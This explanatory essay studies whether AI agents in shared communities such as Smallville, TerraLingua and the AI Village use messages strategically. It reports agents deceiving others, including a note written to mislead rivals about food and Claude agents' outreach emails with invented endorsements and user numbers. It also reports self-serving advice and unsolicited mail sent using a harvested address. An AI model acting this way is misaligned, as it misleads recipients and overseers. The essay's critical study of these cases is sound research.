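# Do AI agents in long-running communities use messages to pursue goals?

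## What these communities are, and what counts as a strategic message

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read, use tools and continue without a human prompting each step. Since 2023, researchers, companies and a charity have put groups of agents in shared settings where they can write to one another. Some groups have run for days, and one has run for more than a year. The agents chat, send emails, post in public and edit shared documents. Some of their messages look strategic, such as when an agent asks for help, recruits others to a plan, or tells a rival something false. It is harder to establish that they are strategic, because a language model can produce a purposeful-sounding message for many reasons, and observers remember the messages that sound purposeful.

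### How an agent reads and sends a message

An agent is built around a model that takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. The scaffold, the software around the model, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and schedule. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) names three additions that turn a language model into an agent: a memory that outlasts a session, access to tools, and the freedom to act unprompted or to ignore a trigger. "Unprompted" means that no person has to ask, though the scaffold still prompts the model at every step.

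Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop behind the AI Village, a project in which each agent has its own computer and all of them share a group chat. Suppose one agent asks in the chat whether anyone has started on a flyer. For each of the other agents, the scaffold builds a prompt from the organisers' description of the situation and tools, the memory the agent has written, and a record of recent events. That record includes the question about the flyer and the agent's own latest actions and recorded reasoning. Recorded reasoning is the text a model produces before acting, and it is not a dependable account of why the model acted. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool from a menu, such as clicking at a point on the screen or sending a message to the chat. If it sends a message about the flyer, the server posts it, and the other agents receive it as a line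 of text in their next prompts. The server then takes a new screenshot and builds a new prompt, and the loop repeats.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so the record of recent events cannot grow indefinitely. After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. This note is added to the end of the agent's memory file, and a new session begins. When the file gets too long, the agent has to condense it. The agent keeps the file even when its goal changes, but a plan it makes on Monday affects what it does on Thursday only if the plan is in the file, in the organisers' standing instructions, or somewhere the agent happens to look again. Binksmith reports that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

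### Where agents write

Channels differ in who can read a message and whether the reader has to look for it. In the AI Village's group chat, the scaffold copies recent messages into the prompt of every agent in the room, so readers don't have to look for them and the sender doesn't choose a recipient. A direct message goes to an agent the sender chose, and that choice is evidence of what the sender wanted. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of the same name, where agents had separate tools for talking to one agent, whispering, speaking to everyone, pinning notes to a billboard and writing in a private diary. The researchers logged every use, so an observer can compare what an agent told its neighbour with what it wrote for itself.

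Email reaches people outside the group. The sender has to choose an address, and the recipient doesn't have to open the message. Village agents often leave their own incoming mail unread. After seeing agents overestimate how much their messages would help recipients, the organisers began requiring approval before an agent writes to a stranger. Mail sent under that rule reflects the organisers' judgement as well as the agents'.

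Public posts and shared documents, such as Google Docs, code repositories and wiki pages, are open to whoever comes by, but other agents can also edit the documents. Documents also remain after their writers stop being active. On the wiki studied in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026), agents typically stayed active for about two hours, while a typical page stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. Pages that stay up may still go unread. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes agents that write guides for newcomers and then never point a newcomer to them.

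### The communities

Five types of setting have produced most of the evidence.

- A simulated town is a software world with buildings and a clock, in which each agent plays a resident. Park and colleagues at Stanford built the best-known early one, Smallville, in 2023 and ran it for at most seven simulated days. Emergence World ran for 15 days with ten agents, who could vote on rules and even vote to remove one another.
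- The AI Village puts agents on the open internet, where they work towards goals such as organising an event. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, and by Kozobarich's account it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight.
- In a supervised deployment, researchers give agents real accounts and then test how they behave. For the study *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave six agents chat, email and a command line, each on an isolated virtual machine.
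- An agent social network is a public forum for agents. The main one is Moltbook, which *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) describes as a Reddit-style platform whose account holders are autonomous AI agents.
- An improvised message board is a place that agents turned into a channel although nobody meant it for one. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares two cases from 2026, both involving OpenAI agents with no sanctioned way to reach one another. One group wrote on a dormant German programming wiki. The other wrote messages into the directory names of a shared store of software packages.

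### Assigned and emergent goals

An assigned goal is written in the agent's instructions. The Village organisers post theirs in the chat, usually on a Monday, and repeat it in each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model sees at every step. One such goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. A campaign of more than 120 emails followed, according to an AI-written summary in the project timeline kept by AI Digest, the charity behind the Village. The assignment to make a popular game is enough to explain an email asking a stranger to try it, without assuming a hidden motive.

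An emergent goal is an aim that nobody assigned and that observers infer from what an agent repeatedly does. The label is easy to apply too widely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents already set themselves useful interim aims without instruction, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding job. An agent that asks its neighbours for data may likewise be taking a step towards the score it was built to pursue. Some goals in the Village fall between assigned and emergent, because every few weeks the organisers tell the agents to choose their own.

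Claims about emergent goals often rest on text alone. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of Moltbook, concludes from posts about memory, resources and security that agents there had acquired "instrumental survival drives" that nobody programmed. But a habit of writing about survival would explain the posts equally well. Evidence for a drive would have to come from outside the posts, for instance from agents using their limited actions to make backups that their task does not require.

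### Five questions to ask of a message

A strategic message is one whose content, recipient or timing the sender chose because it would advance the sender's goal. Nobody can observe that choice, and biologists, who have the same problem with animals, rely on outward signs. For *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication*, Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues (2025) placed a tray of apples out of reach of 17 semi-captive elephants and had a person hand over all the remaining apples, one apple, or an empty tray. Almost all the elephants' gestures came when the person was there and watching, and the elephants switched to new gestures after getting the empty tray. They kept gesturing more after getting one apple than after getting all of them, but the empty tray produced no such increase. Mixed results like these are one reason to look for several signs at once. *Chimpanzee Alarm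 Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* gives another reason: each sign alone has a simpler explanation. For example, an animal might signal more in company merely because company excites it.

For agents, the same approach leads to five questions.

1. Did the agent write the message, or did its operator (the person or organisation that set it up and wrote its instructions)?
2. Can an observer identify the goal without using the message as evidence?
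3. Did the content, recipient or timing vary with the goal?
4. Did the agent follow up and adapt?
5. Did recipients act differently because of the message?

It can be unclear who wrote a message even when the logs are complete. Until August 2025, any viewer could post in the Village chat, and some viewers sent the agents on random quests. Researchers also plant messages. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) left a note from a fictitious "Agent 006" in a shared folder to see who would answer.

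Evidence of an agent's goal must be independent of the message that the goal is meant to explain, because otherwise the reasoning is circular. If the only sign that an agent wants allies is a message asking for allies, saying that it wants allies doesn't explain the message. A system prompt provides independent evidence, and votes, payments or files can too.

The best way to tell whether messages varied with the goal is a control run, which repeats the same setting with one thing changed. Eichhorn and colleagues built their main experiment this way. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a message board without telling the agents to use it. In some runs all five agents had the same functions, in others they had none in common, and nobody told them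 which. In runs with 16 test inputs per function, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol posted about as often in both settings before any agent had read a peer's message, 3.4 times per run with no functions in common and 3.6 times with all in common. After the first such reading, it posted 7.7 times per run with none in common and 31.8 times with all in common. The assigned goal was the same in both settings, but after that first reading the agents posted more when peers' data could help them meet it.

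An agent can adapt by no longer posting. In one run with no shared functions, a Sol agent answered a proposal to pool data by reporting that the values did not match, then finished its work without posting again. A single message followed by silence is weaker evidence of adapting when no such reason is recorded, since the agent may have lost track of the conversation.

Whether a message is strategic doesn't depend on its effect on recipients, since a well-aimed email can go unread and a careless remark can redirect a whole group. In the same experiment, Google's Argon 4 raised its average score from 0.629 to 0.943 with the board, where 1 is perfect. That is strong evidence that the channel as a whole changed what the agents did, but not that any particular post did, because Eichhorn and colleagues recorded what agents posted and retrieved but not what they used. An agent can also post without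 influencing its peers. With 16 or more test inputs and all functions shared, no peer read any of the posts by Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

A message that meets all five criteria still doesn't show how the agent works internally. Animal studies often treat the recipient's response as a stand-in for what the signaller meant. According to *Intentional gestural communication amongst red-capped mangabeys (Cercocebus torquatus)*, they can show at most that the signaller "behaves as if" it had a goal in mind. The same limit applies to logs of agent behaviour.

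### Rival explanations

The simplest non-strategic explanation for an agent's behaviour is that the operator asked for it. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute discuss an experiment in which researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and the models did. They argue that this result cannot rule out that models simply follow instructions. Similarly, an agent whose role description calls it a conflict mediator will send conciliatory messages whether or not it is being strategic.

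Imitation is harder to rule out. AI models learn from text full of human schemes and can imitate a schemer when prompted. They also copy what is in front of them. De Marzo and colleagues found that on the German wiki, a page that filled a fifth of the recent-edits list drew about a fifth of newcomers' choices among the pages shown, and agents picked up names and wording in similar proportion. Simple copying models with no goals reproduced how agents clustered on pages and what they called themselves. But the model of page choice takes each agent's number of edits from the record, so it explains where agents gathered better than why they wrote at all.

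Agents also fabricate, fluently stating things that are false. Kozobarich recounts how Village agents hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and took the humans' correction for gaslighting. Such false messages are not lies, because deception, as Summerfield and colleagues define it, requires the agent to mislead another while privately holding an accurate picture of the facts. Akkil and colleagues check suspect messages in Emergence World against the town's records, for example by comparing an agent's claim to have no credits with its actual balance. This check shows whether the claim was false, but it takes further evidence to show whether the agent had the true figure in view when it wrote the message.

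Stale memory causes some false messages. Each time an agent rewrites its notes, it tends to keep the conclusions and drop the doubts that went with them. It may then tell its colleagues that an issue is resolved because an old note lists it as resolved. This can look like a cover-up to a reader who knows that the fault persists.

The last explanation is that observers may read too much into what they see. In the 1970s the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the episode became famous, though nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm for ape language collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs. Agent communities produce far more text than anyone can read, and the Village organisers acknowledge that they can report only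 a fraction of it. According to Simon, the investigators of the package-store incident warn that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. A single striking case shows that something can happen, but not how often or why.

### "I will own the spreadsheet"

Suppose four agents are assigned the goal of organising a park cleanup, and one writes in the group chat, "I will own the spreadsheet." This example is invented, but similar messages are common in project chats.

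The logs would show whether the model produced the words itself and whether the operator had instructed it to announce what it was working on. If so instructed, the operator deserves much of the credit for the message. The goal is easy to establish because the cleanup was in the system prompt before the message was written. The only evidence for a different goal, such as control over the project, would be the word "own", which is common in office English and in training text.

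To test whether the message varied with the goal, a researcher could run the same four agents on separate projects, where a shared spreadsheet helps nobody. If the message appears just as often, it is a habit. If it appears only in the joint project, and mostly when a second agent is about to start a duplicate sheet, its timing fits the goal. The agent follows up if it creates the sheet, posts the link, and asks again when nobody fills in the volunteer numbers. If it never opens a spreadsheet, its announcement was empty, unless a memory rewrite deleted the promise before the agent could act on it.

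The other three might then abandon their own sheets and send in their rows. They might have settled on one sheet anyway, so this run should be compared with runs in which the scaffold withholds that line from them. If duplicate sheets multiply without it, the message had an effect. It would then count as a strategic message that served the cleanup, but there would still be no evidence that the agent sought control of the project.

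## Simulated towns: goals planted by researchers and spread by conversation

The spreadsheet example depended on running the same scene twice with one thing changed. This is easiest in a simulated town, where researchers can restart the world, rewrite a resident's instructions and read everything the residents say to each other. Researchers also supply most of the goals. In the best-known towns, they planted an intention in one or a few agents, as a line in a starting memory or character description, and watched whether it spread to the others through conversation. A planted intention is an assigned goal, so its origin is known, but it is harder to tell whether the agent's messages advanced it.

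### How a Smallville resident comes to speak

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in Smallville, a game world resembling The Sims, and ran them on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job, family and neighbours, which the scaffold split into separate starting memories.

A resident's full history would not fit in a prompt, so the scaffold kept a log of everything the resident saw, did and heard, and picked entries from it. It gave each entry three scores. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave when the entry was new, such as 2 for cleaning a room or 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measured how close the entry was in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescaled each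 score to run from 0 to 1, added the three, and put the entries with the highest totals into the prompt.

Two further steps, reflection and planning, added entries to the log. Two or three times a day, the model reflected by reading the latest 100 entries, writing three questions that could be answered from them, and recording its conclusions. Without reflections, a student named Klaus said he would most like to spend an hour with the dorm neighbour he kept passing, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. To plan, the model sketched the day in five to eight blocks, then divided these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes.

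Conversations began when one resident noticed another. The scaffold summarised what the first knew about the second and prompted the model to decide whether to react. If the decision was to talk, the model wrote an opening line from that summary. The other resident's reply was based on its own memories and the dialogue so far. A planted intention could therefore shape a conversation only if the scaffold retrieved it, or a plan derived from it, when two residents met.

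### The party and the candidacy

Park and colleagues gave two agents one goal each in a simulation that ran for two game days. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. Sam Moore wanted to run for mayor. At the start, no other agent knew about either goal.

Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them. She spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the cafe and asked Maria, a regular customer, to help. That night Maria invited Klaus, and he accepted. The researchers had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her character description, so her invitation may reflect another planted goal rather than one that grew out of Isabella's.

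At the end, the researchers interviewed all 25 residents and traced each claim to know about the party or the candidacy to the conversation it came from. Thirteen residents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy. None had made it up. Of the twelve invited residents, five came to the party. Three of the other seven cited conflicts, such as a painter who was busy with his upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had not planned to come that day. Another resident, Tom, remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party.

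Isabella's invitations do well on several of the five questions in the previous section. The model wrote them, an observer can identify her goal without reading them, and she followed up by gathering materials and recruiting help. But there was no comparison run in which Isabella invited nobody. Maria was often at the cafe anyway, and other guests may have been too, so it is unclear how many guests came because of the invitations. Park and colleagues measured who had heard of Sam's candidacy, but not whether talking about it won him votes.

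The residents were also very agreeable. Others suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to Isabella, and she rarely said no, though neither idea suited her character. Over time she took on other residents' interests as her own. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, is the cause. When residents agree to almost anything, their agreement is weak evidence that a message was persuasive.

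### What the ablation measured

*Generative Agents* includes an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. It measured how believable residents' interview answers were and did not test their social behaviour. One hundred people each watched a replay of a resident's life and then ranked five sets of answers by believability. The questions included "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" and what the resident would do about a burning breakfast. One set came from the full system, three from versions without access to some or all of the memory log, and one from crowdworkers playing the resident.

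Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflections and 25.6 without reflections or plans. The crowdworkers scored 23.0, and the version with no access to the log scored 21.2.

All the versions answered on behalf of residents who had already lived through the same two days under the full system, so the invitations and the party came before anything was removed. The ratings therefore show how convincingly an agent could talk about its life, not whether the party would have happened without the removed parts. Park and colleagues chose not to re-run the town for each version because the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. Researchers usually solve this by running each version many times and comparing averages, but that was expensive in 2023, when two game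 days took several days to simulate and cost thousands of dollars.

### Project Sid and the tax vote

*Project Sid*, by the company Altera (2024), applied the same idea in the video game Minecraft, with groups of ten to more than a thousand agents. One of its experiments comes closer to testing persuasion because it compared several versions of the same village.

Each run lasted 20 minutes and had 29 agents. Twenty-five were constituents, who had occupations such as builder, paid tax and voted. Three were influencers, and one managed the election from a remote spot. The law required constituents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest at each of five collections. Five minutes in, constituents and influencers submitted written feedback on the law. The election manager turned the feedback into amendments, the constituents voted, and the revised law took effect halfway through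 the run, before five more collections.

Altera scripted the influencers' goals and their decision to campaign, but the models came up with the arguments and chose whom to talk to. In the anti-tax runs, one influencer was Thorin, a warrior and community leader. His prompt said that a 20% tax was far too high, that 5–10% was about right, and that he approached other agents to win their support. In the pro-tax runs, a miner named Lira wanted at least 25%.

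Before the vote, constituents paid about 20% in tax whichever influencers were present. Afterwards they paid less in the anti-tax runs and more in the pro-tax runs. In one anti-tax run, the legal tax rate dropped to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. Altera ran each configuration four times. When it froze the law so that amendments had no effect, payments stayed level, so talk alone did not change what constituents paid. When it removed several modules from the agents, payments rose after the vote under both kinds of influencer.

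The contrast between pro-tax and anti-tax runs is good evidence that the influencers' position affected the outcome, but it may not have done so through conversation. Influencers also filed feedback, and the election manager's prompt asked for amendments reflecting all opinions. Three influencers could thus get a tax cut onto the ballot without persuading anyone, and constituents inclined to approve whatever they were shown would then pass it. The stripped-down runs are somewhat at odds with this explanation, because the anti-tax influencers in them got no cut. But Altera describes the agents in those runs in two ways. One passage says they lacked the social, goal and grounding modules. Another says they kept only memory, skill execution and the central decision-making module, which would leave no module for talking. Under either description, too much changed at once to attribute the difference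 to conversation. Altera had no runs without influencers, and none in which influencers could file feedback but not speak.

In a larger simulation of 500 agents, Altera included 20 priests of a parody religion, the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their prompts described them as determined to spread their faith to as many people as possible. The number of converts rose throughout a run of more than two hours. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that named the religion while declining an invitation would therefore count as a convert. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could not have fallen. The measure shows how far the topic spread, not whether agents changed their beliefs.

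In both experiments, the assigned roles are enough to explain the campaign speeches and the sermons. Nothing outside the game depended on the result, and a constituent who voted for higher taxes gave up some planks and stone. Agents in the AI Village, by contrast, write to real people who have their own reasons to refuse. Altera acknowledges that its agents lacked robust drives of their own, such as survival and curiosity.

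### TerraLingua: scarce food and short lives

In its main version, *TerraLingua* (Paolo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only minimal guidance about what to do. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid where food was scarce and clustered. An agent died when its energy ran out or after 100 time steps. It could have offspring, and it could give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one. At each step it chose one action and could also broadcast a message to nearby agents. It could leave written notes, which the researchers call artifacts, and these could outlast their writers. The prompts did assign personality traits, including honesty and dominance, so the researchers still partly scripted the agents' characters.

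Agents introduced themselves, reported food, asked for help and announced their movements. One said it was heading for a particular piece of food and added, "Please adjust your paths accordingly!" Such a message could well help the sender by keeping rivals away. Another agent offered 5 energy to anyone who contributed a new food location. In an early quarrel, an agent called being11 took energy from being14 twice, and being14 threatened to defend itself. Being11 then moved north, saying it wanted to find resources and avoid conflict. The threat may have worked, but being11 may have moved only to look for food, and one exchange is not enough to tell.

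The clearest candidate for a strategic message is a note titled FoodWarning1, which said that food was reportedly sparse in the south. The agent's recorded reasoning reads, "I created FoodWarning1 to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse". The agent hoped that others would stay away and leave it a clear path. This motive was recorded outside the message and matches the effect the message would have. The note is therefore reasonable evidence of at least one attempt at deception, though recorded reasoning may not reflect what drove the model. Showing that the deception succeeded would require evidence that agents who read the note then avoided the south. Paolo and colleagues found deception rare and altruism common, which they attributed to the cooperative bias of the model's training.

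They ran eight versions of the world, five times each. The versions varied the food supply, the length of history in the prompt, the personality traits, the instructions about motivation, and the cost and visibility of notes. Broadcasts stayed on in every version. Communication appeared consistently in all eight, including the one with plentiful food, which would be expected if much of it were habit.

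The version closest to a test of messages let agents write notes but made the notes invisible afterwards. Populations there lasted 2,250.6 steps on average, compared with 1,671.4 in the main version, so readable notes did not help populations last and may have hurt them. Paolo and colleagues suggest that agents coped better with less to process. This fits with another result, in which populations lasted only 755.2 steps when agents saw 20 steps of history instead of one. With five runs per version, chance could explain some of these gaps.

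Notes seem to have mattered more for how agents treated one another. When notes were invisible, the rate of altruistic behaviour was at its lowest and the rate of aggression was at its highest. Claude models read the logs and tagged these events, so both rates, unlike survival times, depend on how the models classified events. Paolo and colleagues also report that about 41% of the agents in a note-writer's community read a given note, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers defined the communities partly by who had exchanged notes with whom.

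Late in one run, some notes contained orders for all beings to report to a set of coordinates. Other notes replied with manifestos for independence, and a new order followed with a threat of destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The notes don't show whether anyone obeyed, so they aren't evidence of influence, even though the exchange reads like a political struggle.

### Worlds with messaging switched off

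A few studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to the missing control run. Akkil and colleagues ran Emergence World five times from the same starting conditions, changing only the underlying models and leaving messaging on throughout. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the death of the whole population, but the design can't show whether messages contributed to them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt that town and ran it 79 times. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, they concluded from the large variation under identical rules that such studies need several runs per condition. Najarro and colleagues add that a result should hold when incidental details of the software change, or it may be an artefact of the set-up.

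*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) has a suitable design but too few runs. Its agents share a limited natural resource, and the experimenters can separately switch on information about neighbours, declarations of future plans, deception and a memory of reputations. They ran each of the 96 combinations only once, so a difference between any two could be luck. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) has ten trials per condition. Societies died out soonest when the experimenters removed both the agents' ability to learn from more successful peers and a procedure for proposing and voting on a shared rule. Their mean survival time was 16.2, compared with 21.0 otherwise. Only one of those two channels involves agents writing to one another, so the combined result is weak evidence about messages alone.

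*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions, and agents that correctly answered the same question split the reward. Each token, or piece of text, used energy. The amount grew with the square root of the model's size, so the largest model used one and a half times as much per token as the smallest. An agent that ran out of energy was inactive until another agent donated some. Before each round, every agent recommended an action to every other agent, and the experimenters could remove this discussion. The assigned goal was to maximise the agent's own energy in competitive runs and the group's energy in cooperative runs. Each version ran five times, for up to 30 rounds.

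| Average per run | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes over the same question, competitive | 12.8 | 21.0 |
| Clashes over the same question, cooperative | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Rounds the largest model stayed active, competitive | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Rounds the largest model stayed active, cooperative | 10.4 | 23.6 |

Discussion seems to have helped agents avoid one another's questions, but for the models that struggled most, it used more energy than it was worth. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discussion was vital for coordination. The table probably overstates its benefit, because more agents stayed active without discussion, so more could clash. Another version kept the discussion but deducted the same small amount of energy per token from every model, and no agent ran out. Clashes in that version reached 19.2 in competitive runs and 20.0 in cooperative ones, almost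 as many as without discussion. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with energy to spare had less reason to avoid clashes.

The content of the messages also varied with the assigned goal. Agents in competitive runs more often steered several others towards the same question while choosing a different one themselves, which would leave those others to split a reward. Hansen and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-serving advice, though they note that recommending the same question to several agents is not always irrational. Some agents in competitive runs also asked for donations, but no agent gave one in the standard competitive runs.

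## The AI Village: emails and posts to people outside

Agents in a simulated town can write only to one another, and in Smallville the residents agreed to almost anything. Agents in the AI Village also write to people, who can ignore an email, complain or send money. A favourable reply from a person is therefore stronger evidence that a message was persuasive than a simulated neighbour's agreement. But nobody can rerun the week without the email to see what it changed.

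### Accounts, goals and viewers

Each Village agent has a computer, a GitHub account for storing code, and a Google account that gives it Gmail and lets it sign in to other sites. Binksmith reports that some agents have joined Twitter, the newsletter platform Substack and the dropshipping service Printful this way. The organisers add new frontier models as the leading companies release them, and in 2025 they set a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December that year. The Village had 27 agents in August 2026, and by early December AI Digest listed 64 past and present agents.

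Besides announcing the goal, the organisers typically send only one to four steering messages a week. Viewers had more influence while the group chat was open to them. They helped agents that were stuck, but they also asked for things like a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Binksmith says the chat closed to viewers in August 2025, but Tekofsky says it closed during a merchandise contest that ended in mid-July. Either way, viewers were in the chat for the Village's first fundraiser and its park event, but had lost access before the agents recruited for a study or wrote newsletters.

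### Five results from 2025

| Goal | Result | Viewers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity (from April) | $1,984 | Main source of donations; helped in the chat |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person (from May) | 23 people came | Helped in the chat |
| Run competing merchandise stores (from June) | About $200 in sales | Often the customers; in the chat for at least part of the contest |
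| Run an experiment on human subjects (September) | 39 participants | Often the audience |
| Write Substack posts (late 2025) | 98 subscribers to the most popular newsletter | Often the audience |

Tekofsky says that viewers often served as audience and customers for the last three goals, but gives no numbers. Tekofsky (2026) is clearer about the fundraiser, saying in *More capable AI, less money raised* that its donations came mainly from people watching the agents' progress.

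Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as easily the best performer in that fundraiser. It set up a donation page, tweeted regularly, sent out a press release, and held a public question-and-answer session. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. OpenAI's o1 commented on Reddit to earn the standing it needed to post in relevant forums later, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decided to thank donors by email, because thanked donors are more likely to give again, but it made up the address after drafting the email. The Reddit comments and the thank-you email were both meant to bring a later benefit, so they count as strategic even though neither plan worked.

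The park event depended on a decision by the organisers. The agents, led by OpenAI's o3, spent weeks emailing venues. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says that by day 20 the organisers had asked them to give up on venues and choose a park. O3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began tweeting. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* also credits the agents with recruiting a master of ceremonies and sending a feedback survey. On 18 June, 23 people came and heard an interactive science fiction story the agents had written. Free pizzas arrived while the agents were still working out how to order them, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), so somebody who knew about the event was probably helping.

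In the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 made the largest profit, $126, after publishing many promotional articles on the free publishing site Telegraph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales by cutting its prices. Viewers could help the agents, but some fooled them with a hoax about surging squirrel stocks, according to an AI-written summary from AI Digest.

The study offers rare evidence of how strangers responded. Claude Opus wrote personalised emails to more than 25 professors at universities including MIT and Stanford, and AI Digest puts the response rate at essentially zero. The agents still collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, mostly from men aged 25 to 34 with degrees. That profile could easily fit people who follow an AI project, but AI Digest doesn't say where the participants came from. AI Digest's *Research Robots* reports that the survey left out the conditions the experiment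 was meant to compare, so the responses were of little use.

The newsletter total is also consistent with subscribers who already followed the Village. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in one week but had only 106 when Tekofsky wrote her report on the year, though it may have stopped promoting the newsletter once the goal changed. None of the five cases includes a count of people who first heard of the Village from an agent's message and then acted on it, which would best measure the outreach.

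### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025, the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checked which benefits a person might be eligible for. When a campaign on Reddit was blocked, the agents turned to emailing charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They wrote to more than 50, according to AI Digest's AI-written timeline. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) reports that one charity, Heifer International, replied to both Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and turned both down. The timeline wrongly says that the agents got no replies.

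Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to show that the charity had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product. Kozobarich thinks the refusal was probably automated, in which case Heifer may have sent it without anyone looking at the tool.

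The agents then saved the claim in their memory files as something to include in future outreach. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew from a review to a worldwide rollout. In one version, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut their screening time by 90%.

The emails promoting the puzzle game, the agents' goal from 3 November, went to journalists and podcast hosts. The agents had no reply from Heifer to misread this time, but the emails drifted in the same way. Most stayed accurate for the first five to ten messages, though Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start. All four Claude agents made false claims in both campaigns:

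| Agent | Claims about the benefits tool | Claims about the puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer's Senior Director had tested it | The agent had followed the recipient's channel "for years" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more NGOs were joining | Major healthcare organisations had deployed it nationwide |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes | Invented testimonials and user numbers |
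| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally | Many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up |

In about two weeks, these four agents tried to send around 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

The other models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven, with similar claims about Heifer and some made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. The AI Village post suggests that GPT-5 might have fabricated as much as the Claude agents if it had sent dozens. Gemini might also have become less truthful with more emails, since most of the Claude agents' game emails were accurate at first. The Claude agents produced more false outreach than the other models, but these counts can't establish which model would be most truthful over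 the same number of emails.

The content of these emails fairly clearly served the assigned goals. Nearly all the reported errors made the tool or the game more attractive, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes have made them look worse. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers, the only purpose it gave in its recorded reasoning was "to demonstrate relevance". This shows why it included the numbers, but not whether it recognised that they were false. The organisers found no stated intent to lie in the Claude agents' reasoning. Opus 4.1 kept sending the claim of social proof while its memory file held both that claim and the rejection.

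Imitation could explain much of this without any plan to deceive. Promotional emails usually mention satisfied customers and growing use, and a model writing one may include such claims even if it has nothing true to report. Researchers could test this by having the same agents email the same charities asking only for criticism of the tool. If those emails still included Heifer's endorsement, imitation would be the better explanation. The invented addresses are also evidence against a well-planned campaign, because a false endorsement can't persuade people who never receive it.

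### Acts of kindness

At Christmas 2025 the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and one of the acts they chose was sending thank-you emails. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to the creators of well-known programming languages, including Rob Pike, who helped create Go and the text encoding UTF-8. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the Village's logs to reconstruct how the email to Pike came about.

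The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Its computer session ended three times, after it typed the address, the subject line, and the body of the message. Each time, it noted what remained and started again. After clicking send, it confirmed that its sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages. It then marked its third act of kindness complete and began looking for a fourth recipient.

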